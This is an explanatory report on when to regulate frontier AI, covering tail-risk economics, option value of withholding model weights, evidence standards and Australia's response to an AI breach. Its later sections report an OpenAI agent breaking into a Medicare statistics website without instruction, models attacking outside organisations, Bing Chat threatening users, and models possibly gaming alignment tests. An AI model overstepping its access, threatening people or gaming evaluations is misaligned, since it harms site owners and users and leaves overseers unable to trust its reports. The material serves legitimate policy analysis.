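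Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be, based on the value of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of losing it. The same formula gives 33% at 100 times annual consumption and 98% at 10,000 times. Economists have no good way to choose among these values.

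The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. The loss from near-zero consumption must have no limit, and either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the theorem's assumptions, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also studied falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that the tail was probably too thin for the theorem to hold at normal levels of risk aversion. However, a record of wars and depressions is weak evidence about a disaster unlike any of them.

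Nordhaus's most useful objection for legislators is that the theorem doesn't identify a policy to adopt. An enormous expected loss is a reason to act only if the action would reduce it. If no available policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much they added to the expected loss. Even for climate change, the evidence for the theorem is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested it on three climate models and found that two did not support it, while the third did when it gave enough weight to the distant future.

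### Fat tails of harm and benefit from AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible disasters comparable to climate change, though he considered climate change more worrying. Part of his argument applies well to AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show how bad one could be.

The theorem itself applies less well to AI. Human extinction is the worst outcome in Jones's models, and its cost to people alive today is very large but finite, so the expected loss is that cost multiplied by the probability of extinction. Legislators who also count future generations may put the cost far higher, but they then face Weitzman's problem of choosing a limit.

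AI might also bring extraordinary benefits, but extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, so a fat tail of financial gains may not cancel a fat tail of losses. For the same reason, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk in Jones's table for people with a coefficient of 2 or 3. Large gains in health do not lose value in this way, and neither does any help AI gives in preventing other catastrophes, such as pandemics. A fat-tailed risk therefore supports early rules only if there is good reason to think they would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe.

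### When the main inputs are guesses

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, Jones's model recommends 40 years of AI if the yearly risk is 1% and none if it is 2%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The ranges used earlier to illustrate the chance of extinction average 4.6% or 1.3%, depending on how one spreads the probability within them. Jones's cut-off of 1.9%, for a coefficient of 3 and no increase in lifespan, lies between these averages, so someone could accept the model and the ranges and still not know whether to adopt AI.

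A cheap rule needs to reduce risk only slightly to break even. Suppose a US testing rule costs $1 billion a year for ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 340,000. If the rule removed 1% of the risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the risk was above about 0.03%.

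A halt to frontier training that cost 1% of output a year for ten years would have to lower the chance of extinction by much more, about 0.085 percentage points, to be worthwhile. If it also delayed treatments that would have saved one American in a thousand, the required reduction would rise to 0.185 points. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how much medical progress it would delay, which is also uncertain and can only be guessed.

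The cost of the cheap rule hardly matters, but it is difficult to know whether the rule lowers the risk at all. Nobody can measure a change of one in 340,000, and an opponent could claim that the rule helps a less careful competitor and so raises the risk by the same amount. The same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap measure against almost any imaginable route to extinction. Legislators need evidence that an economic model cannot supply about how a particular rule would work, such as whether tests find dangerous abilities and whether developers fix what the tests find.

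## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting to learn

Governments and companies can often put off deciding whether to adopt a technology until they know more about it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the chance to wait affects a decision when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered a landowner who can preserve wild land this year and still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If the owner will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it is worth more than the benefits it brings this year. The difference is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

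### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. A company can still change or withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot get them back after publishing them. The UK parliamentary committee that called for an AI bill in November also wanted safeguards on irreversible releases.

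Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a new model, and only two periods matter. Publication brings benefits of 10 per period. There is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a one-time harm of 100. If the company waits, tests will show for certain by the second period whether the model is dangerous. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Model is safe (85%) | Model is dangerous (15%) | Expected value |
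|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −80 | 5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back, learn, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |

A regulator who compares only the first two rows would allow publication, because 5 is better than 0. Holding back is worth 8.5, because it avoids the harm even though it gives up the first period's benefits.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation in a simple form. Applied to the second period of this example, it is:

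option value = E[max(publish, don't publish)] − max(E[publish], E[don't publish])

E is the expected value. The first term is the value of the second period if the company learns before it chooses, which is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5. The second term is the value of that period if the company has to choose without learning. Publishing would then be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so the company would not publish and would get 0. The option value is therefore 8.5. It can never be negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns.

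Waiting can be the worse choice even when its option value is positive. If the chance of danger were 5%, the option value would still be 4.5, but publishing now would be worth 15 and holding back only 9.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist for confusing option value with the overall advantage of waiting. They quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. In this example, holding back is better than publishing now only if the chance of danger is above about 11%. Without any prospect of learning, publishing now would be better than never publishing if the chance were below 20%. The prospect of learning therefore changes the decision only between about 11% and 20%.

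People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong support for Henry's prediction that people will commit themselves less today if they expect more information before their later choices.

### Whether knowledge comes from testing or from use

Now suppose that nobody can learn whether the model is dangerous until people outside the company use it. The company learns nothing by holding back for a period, so it then faces the same 15% chance with only one period of benefits left. Publishing at that point would be worth −5, so a company that waited would never publish, and waiting is worth 0. Publishing now is worth 5, so it is again the better choice.

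Real tests fall between these cases. If tests catch a share λ of dangerous models and never wrongly condemn a safe one, then:

value of holding back and testing = 13.5λ − 5

This exceeds 5 only if the tests catch more than about 74% of dangerous models. If two people both put the chance of danger at 15%, the one who thinks tests catch 90% of dangerous models should hold the model back, and the one who thinks they catch 50% should publish it. Much of the disagreement about irreversible AI decisions is therefore about how well testing will reveal what the systems do.

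Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" if it does not require the irreversible step and "dependent" if it does. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil there to sell. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions more often allow independent learning, but stressed that this is an empirical question. They also noted that independent learning usually takes deliberate research. A company that holds a model back for a year without testing it gives up a year's benefits and learns nothing from the delay.

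The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that learning about AI's harms often depends on how much society uses it. He is responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assumed that society learns about the danger however little it uses AI. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI.

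Suppose that using AI everywhere brings benefits of 10 per period and, if it proves harmful, does damage of 50 per period. If society cannot learn from early use, it should use AI this way only if the chance of harm is below 20%. With two periods, if people discover any harm during the first and can then stop, the cut-off rises to about 33%. At a 30% chance of harm, early use is a worthwhile experiment because the 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second period outweighs the expected loss of 5 in the first.

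If people cannot stop using AI once they adopt it, the result depends on their initial expectations. With the same numbers and a 15% chance of harm, they should start with AI in about 70% of its possible uses instead of all of them. With a 21% chance, they should start with about half instead of none. In Gans's model, learning from the laboratory never favours faster adoption, and it favours slower adoption when people are optimistic and adoption is irreversible.

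Gans's assumption is more convincing for some harms than for others. Laboratory tests cannot show how students will study after years with a chatbot, or how a new social media algorithm will change behaviour once millions of people use it. But they can show a good deal about whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus, and testers can first remove the safeguards, as a user of published weights might. If the harm is a pandemic, learning from use means waiting until one happens. The case for learning by use is therefore strongest for gradual harms that people can correct, and weakest for the catastrophes that most concern supporters of early rules.

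Gans's model also has a single decision maker. In practice one country can learn from another's use of AI, which gives every country a reason to let others adopt it first.

Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the usual argument for caution can fail when people can learn only by doing something they cannot undo, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. An AI company, however, can usually learn from real users without taking the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Suppose it offers the model from its own servers in the first period. This brings benefits of 6, and if the model is dangerous, it causes harm of 20 before the company notices and withdraws it. If the company publishes the weights in the second period only if the model has proved safe, the plan is worth 6 − 3 + 8.5, or 11.5, more than any choice in the table. Gans (2024),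 in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. However, a hosted trial may not reveal what people would do with the model once they could remove its safeguards.

### When harm builds up gradually

Publishing a model is a single act, but some harms grow with use. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) analyze a hypothetical product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and the damage depends on their total exposure. They ask whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect scientists to learn more about the danger before the second.

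The prospect of learning more does not always justify more caution now. Better knowledge will let people use the product more sensibly later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But it also makes their future exposure depend on what scientists find, which adds to their uncertainty. Prudent people, whom economists define as those who save more when the future becomes riskier, will respond by consuming less today. Gollier and colleagues show that this second effect is larger only if prudence, measured in a standard way, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. In the most common economic models, this requires a coefficient of risk aversion below 1.

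In their numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, expecting scientists to learn more cut today's consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when exposure could later fall only through natural decay. With a coefficient of 2, more learning raised consumption if exposure was reversible and had mixed effects if it was not. Estimates of the coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, and Jones's calculations use values of 1 or more. Someone who accepts Jones's values therefore cannot use this model to argue that expected scientific progress is in itself a reason for caution.

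This complicates arguments about slow harms, such as a growing dependence on AI. It matters less for publishing model weights, where the choice is all or nothing and the simpler argument from 1974 applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

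### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting has option value only if people can still act on what they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that they often cannot. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time a technology's effects are clear, other technologies, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is expensive and slow.

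His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the dependence on oil. By 1980 everyone could see those problems, but whole cities had grown up around driving.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means governments should keep several technical options available and prefer projects with low fixed costs when they don't know what correcting a mistake would cost. Collingridge was wary of large, expensive systems with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations, because they are hard to change afterwards. He also thought that competition between companies or countries makes correction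 harder by narrowing the options anyone considers.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy objects that this advice requires forecasts that Collingridge thought impossible. He points out that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, so nobody could have known how much to pay for the ability to correct it. Flexibility costs money, and the mistakes it guards against may turn out to be trivial. Croy more modestly advises making sure that at least some of the options people develop are easy to correct.

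The objection is weaker for AI than it was for early cars. Developers already test for several specific dangers, though nobody can list every harm, and they know they can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one.

The dilemma is also less absolute than Collingridge's wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about four decades of experience and finds many risks that governments controlled fairly well. Regulators did make manufacturers cut car emissions, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Civil aviation became very safe even though engineers could not predict every failure, because technically competent organisations run it and can build in several layers of protection. Frontier AI has a similar advantage as long as a few companies hold the most capable models, but loses it if the weights are published.

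The article's outlook is less hopeful for technologies that are hard to define, including AI. A rule for "AI" as a whole may cover harmless products and miss dangerous ones. The article also finds that regulators respond more slowly when a harm works in a way nobody had recognised before, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that certain gases destroy the ozone layer. AI help with making biological weapons is a familiar kind of danger, while loss of control over an AI system would be a new one.

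### Laws that are hard to undo

The costs of a policy can be irreversible, as the OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, although supporters of early rules often describe AI as irreversible and regulation as something a legislature can always repeal. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's example of a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low. It cannot quickly recover what it spent on the equipment. A developer that builds a large compliance department is in a similar position, and may want to keep the rule if it burdens new competitors more.

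Suppose a rule costs 5 per period, and there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the rule prevents harm of 20 per period. By the second period, everyone will know whether AI is dangerous.

- A rule that the legislature can never repeal is worth 2.
- Waiting a period, then adopting the rule only if AI is dangerous, is worth 4.5.
- Adopting the rule now and repealing it if AI proves safe is worth 5.5.

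The same rule is better than waiting only if the legislature can repeal it, so people who want early rules have a strong reason to make them easy to undo, for instance with expiry or review clauses. The comparison assumes that the legislature's choice doesn't affect how much people learn. But a rule that makes companies report test results would speed up learning, while a ban on training new models would stop some of it.

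### How reversible each decision is

Few decisions are completely reversible or completely irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, suggests asking how much a decision's effects would fade on their own and how much people could reverse them.

| Decision | How people can reverse it | What they cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | They cannot recall the copies | Control over who uses the model |
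| Widespread use of a hosted model | The company withdraws or changes it, within days if necessary | Skills, staff and older systems that users gave up |
| Passing a statute | The legislature repeals, amends or postpones it | Money spent on compliance and products that companies abandoned |
| Halting research for a year | The research resumes | Benefits that people missed because of the delay |

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest of these to reverse. A website can delete its copy, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. The effects may still fade as defences improve and the model becomes unremarkable. Publication changes little if an equally capable model is already public. For the same reason, holding a model back loses much of its value if a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

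Companies can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did on the Commerce Department's orders in June 2026, but withdrawal would be much harder after years of heavy use. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists cannot easily return to its old methods, and the longer it relies on AI, the closer it comes to the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

Evidence on how easily statutes can be reversed is mixed. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado replaced its 2024 law before companies had to comply with either. Rules may be harder to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around them, and the EU has still not raised its outdated compute threshold. Even so, a bad law is easier to undo than the publication of a model's weights, which no legislature can recall.

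Researchers can resume roughly where they stopped after a year's halt, so most discoveries are delayed rather than lost. But delaying the hypothetical diagnostic system for hospitals by a year would lead to about 2,000 deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths from a published model. A regulator therefore has to compare how many people each decision might kill and how likely that is. A halt to all frontier training could delay many such systems, while keeping one model's weights private would delay few of them, because hospitals could still use the model through its developer.

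## How much evidence a law should require

A regulator who compares the deaths from releasing a model with the deaths from delaying it needs evidence about both. In 2024 several politicians and researchers began to argue that governments should not put strong limits on AI until they have good evidence of danger. Others replied that governments will not get that evidence unless they pass some laws first.

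### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill with the $100 million threshold, would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

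Nobody had seen an AI model cause harm on that scale, and the bill's opponents relied heavily on this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Governor Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he wrote that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

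In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not ask for proof of harm. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and he wanted rules based on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the legislature put much of this into SB 53. The duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents therefore became law a year later, but without the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

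### A higher standard for stronger rules

Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the best-known academic case in 2024, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence. On this view a register of models needs less support than a ban on training them. They also set four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

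- a list of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools
- a list of possible policies
- a plan that matches policies to different conditions in society

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed any departure from existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks.

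Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, since nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. Bommasani's group called for a list of AI risks when a public database of them already existed. The objection about vagueness is fair if the milestones are meant as conditions for acting, because a legislature could then wait indefinitely for a better list.

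Bommasani and a slightly different group returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. They argued that policy should both follow evidence and speed up its production, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. That brought them close to their critics on reporting rules, though the two sides still disagree about how far to trust existing evidence.

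### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers learned little. Casper and colleagues use the case to argue that a government relying on existing evidence will systematically miss some dangers.

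Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can easily count how often a model insults an ethnic group, and a developer can train it to stop. Subtler associations are harder to detect and often survive that training. Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers are wealthier and less diverse than the people their systems affect, and may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India.

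Evidence is scarcest for harms that have not happened before. Casper and colleagues compare AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. The comparison is imperfect because NASA had discounted damage to the seals on earlier flights and engineers' warnings about them. A better comparison would be a system that showed no sign of trouble before it failed.

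Money may distort the evidence too. Abdalla and Abdalla, whom Casper and colleagues cite, found that most of the computer science professors they examined had taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had company ties that the call did not list, including Meta's vice president of AI research and a co-founder of the data company Databricks. Readers should have been told about these ties, but they don't make the argument wrong.

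The bias in the evidence also runs in more than one direction. A company raising money gains from publicity about how powerful its models are, and safety researchers find funding more easily when the danger looks serious. So a legislator can't correct for missing evidence by assuming that it is all bad news.

### Process rules when little is known

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But for process rules, they think it is a reason to adopt them sooner, because these rules improve that understanding.

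Suppose a legislature doesn't know whether models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it bans all models above a certain size, it may ban many harmless ones. If it makes developers test for the ability and report the results, it learns something whichever way the tests turn out.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures, none of which depends on a view about which AI risks are real. Nine require documentation from developers. They would register their frontier models, describe each model's purpose and size, assess its risks, have an outsider assess them too, and plan how to reduce them. They would also report on how people use the model after release, on security, on computing power and on procedures for shutting the model down. Two more measures would let the public see redacted versions of these documents and regulators the full ones, and let courts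 compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers. The remaining four are a government AI institute, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against this list in February 2025. Their ratings add up as follows.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
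| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

These totals no longer describe the law. They include a South Korean act that came into force 11 months later, and they leave out US states, some of which have since passed laws of this kind. They also give every measure equal weight. Britain gets only one point for its AI Security Institute, although the institute tests frontier models and many of the other measures would produce only paperwork. Letting courts compare developers' documents was the only measure that no jurisdiction had proposed.

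### What process rules cost

If a compute threshold is set too low, some companies will have to register models that nobody needed to worry about. Casper and colleagues call this cost "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take on the more burdensome items on the list, such as risk assessments. They give no figures, but they are probably right about a register that covers a handful of very large companies.

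Process rules can be costly and slow. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which are mostly process rules, partly because of the cost to companies. In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it does not forbid any damage. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality reported that a full study had taken four and a half years on average.

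Environmental reviews take so long partly because the agency can't approve a project until the review is finished, and opponents can then sue, claiming it missed something. Only some of the 15 measures share these features. A company can register a model or report an incident without delaying a release, but an outside assessment could cause a delay of months if the law required it before release and few assessors were qualified. Letting courts compare documents would encourage developers to match the most careful company, as Casper and colleagues hope, but it would also give them a reason to write long, defensive reports.

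Documents can also create legal risk for the company that writes them. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website that advises companies not to put safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use them in court. They conclude that governments must make documentation compulsory. This would help, but a law can more easily make a company write a report than make it search thoroughly for problems, and a developer could still choose tests it expected its model to pass.

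Some companies worry less about the paperwork than that reports of danger could prompt stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer when the information is accurate, but less reassuring when tests are poor and a frightening result gets more attention than it deserves.

### Tobacco and the ozone layer

By 1950 British and American researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that it caused the disease in men. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets that year, but the Food and Drug Administration did not gain clear authority over tobacco until 2009. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later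 called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues print the doctor's testimony on tobacco beside the Lofgren letter on SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which. The two sound alike, but people also ask for evidence when they honestly don't know the answer. Tobacco is also a poor precedent for regulating in advance, because the evidence was already strong. A legislature that followed Bommasani's high standard would have acted by 1964, yet the industry kept demanding more proof as the evidence improved. A legislature can guard against this by specifying in advance what evidence would be enough, such as a particular test result.

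Protecting the ozone layer is a closer precedent for acting before harm appears. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But Molina and Rowland could point to well-understood chemistry, and manufacturers had other ways to make a spray can. Forecasts of harm from AI are rarely backed by science that well understood, and the technology rarely has a ready substitute.

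### Counting late warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected 14 histories of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), including those of asbestos, mad cow disease and the industrial chemicals PCBs. In most of them, governments acted years or decades after someone gave a credible warning.

The collection is useful for learning how delay happens, but it can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the agency mostly picked cases in which it already knew harm had followed. Two of the cases, on antibiotics and hormones for farm animals, also don't fit the title. The EU banned the hormones in the 1980s, and scientists still dispute whether they harm people who eat the meat.

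Critics complained that the agency had ignored needless regulation. In its second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine:

- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- the response to a disease of maize called southern corn leaf blight

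The share of precautionary rules that are mistaken can't be inferred from this figure of about 5%, because the 88 cases were ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all such rules. Hansen and Tickner also set aside cases in which the science was unsettled and alarms that had led to no regulation. Those choices make sense for their question, which was whether governments had regulated things that were safe. But proving that something is safe is very hard, so a mistaken rule can easily stay in the unsettled category for decades. And when companies abandoned products because of a rule, nobody had the chance to show that those products were harmless.

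A false alarm can also hurt people. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a pandemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Neither volume gives a rate of true or false warnings that a legislator could apply to AI.

### Who produces the evidence about AI

Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. It also lists weaknesses in that argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

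In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

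This is reassuring about last summer's models but much less so about their successors, because limited capability stops being a safeguard as models improve. It also shows what a legislature might miss if it had only the public report. The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their work as "relatively lightweight", and had to give the company the right to veto or redact it, though Anthropic made no redactions.

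METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So even with extensive private data, a developer and an outside evaluator could disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared.

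Outside scrutiny has already led a company to find an incident it had missed. After the first disclosures of models attacking outside organisations, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff gathering material for METR in August found a further set of records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so if nobody outside had asked for the records.

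More disclosure won't be enough where nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for testing whether a more powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on tests of alignment, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on those tests. Regulators could therefore wait a very long time if the law required strong evidence of this danger before they acted, and so could developers if it required strong evidence of safety.

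*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that industry does not gain control of the information regulators use through public comments alone. However, the study counted citations, and the most useful evidence about a frontier model is often a test result that the developer has never published.

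### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia shows what can happen when a government waits for an incident, although it had begun to change its mind beforehand. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out the earlier plan, which was to study advanced AI "to inform when and how to respond". White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reports that by July 2026 the government had decided on mandatory AI standards, with a law expected in early 2027. *Office of AI*, a page from the prime minister's department, describes those standards mostly in terms of copyright and data centres' use of energy and water.

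By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal system without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models. On 18 June, early on the 19th in Canberra, it was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from a national health institute, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of the program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

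OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the site noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. White calls the breach the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and the company's response.

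The government published its inquiry on 10 November. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government's procedures, which suited attacks by malicious people but did not work well for an AI agent that had broken in while doing research. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a legal deadline for reporting AI safety incidents.

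Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator the same day. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists what frontier companies would have to do:

- keep security controls in place while developing and running their models
- manage serious risks from the models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
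- follow the standards as the government updates them

The regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties. The government has not said how large the penalties would be, when it will introduce a bill or what compliance would cost. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law.

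Supporters of waiting can fairly cite this case. The breach did little damage, because the agent took only aggregated data that has since become public. It revealed specific weaknesses, and within two months of OpenAI's email the government had a plan to fix them. Ministers could design a reporting duty around a real failure instead of guessing what might go wrong.

But the government could respond only because OpenAI searched its records and decided to tell it. If nobody has to report incidents, a government that waits for evidence may not know when that evidence exists. Most of the six duties are process rules similar to those already in force in California and the EU, so Australia could have adopted them before June without predicting this breach. California's incident rule, however, might well not have applied to the breach, because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a greater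 catastrophic risk, and the break-in hurt nobody. A reporting rule meant to provide early warning has to cover minor incidents too.

Australia was also fortunate in the kind of incident it had. AI agents run billions of times and can reach many unimportant websites, so a government can reasonably expect some small break-ins before a disastrous one. It has less reason to expect that the first release of a dangerous virus made with AI will be harmless. Even for break-ins, the response is slow. Information Age reported in December that the government planned to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027, so another breach before the law takes effect would fall under the same rules as the first.

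## The case against regulating in advance

Australia will write its new law after a real breach that it can learn from. Opponents of regulating in advance think governments should usually wait for a real incident like this before legislating, and they needn't believe that AI is safe to think so. Their strongest argument starts from how little a legislature knows. An early rule imposes burdens at once, while its benefits depend on a forecast of which dangers will appear. Even if the forecast is wrong, the rule may leave a few large companies or the government with more power than before.

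### Permissionless innovation

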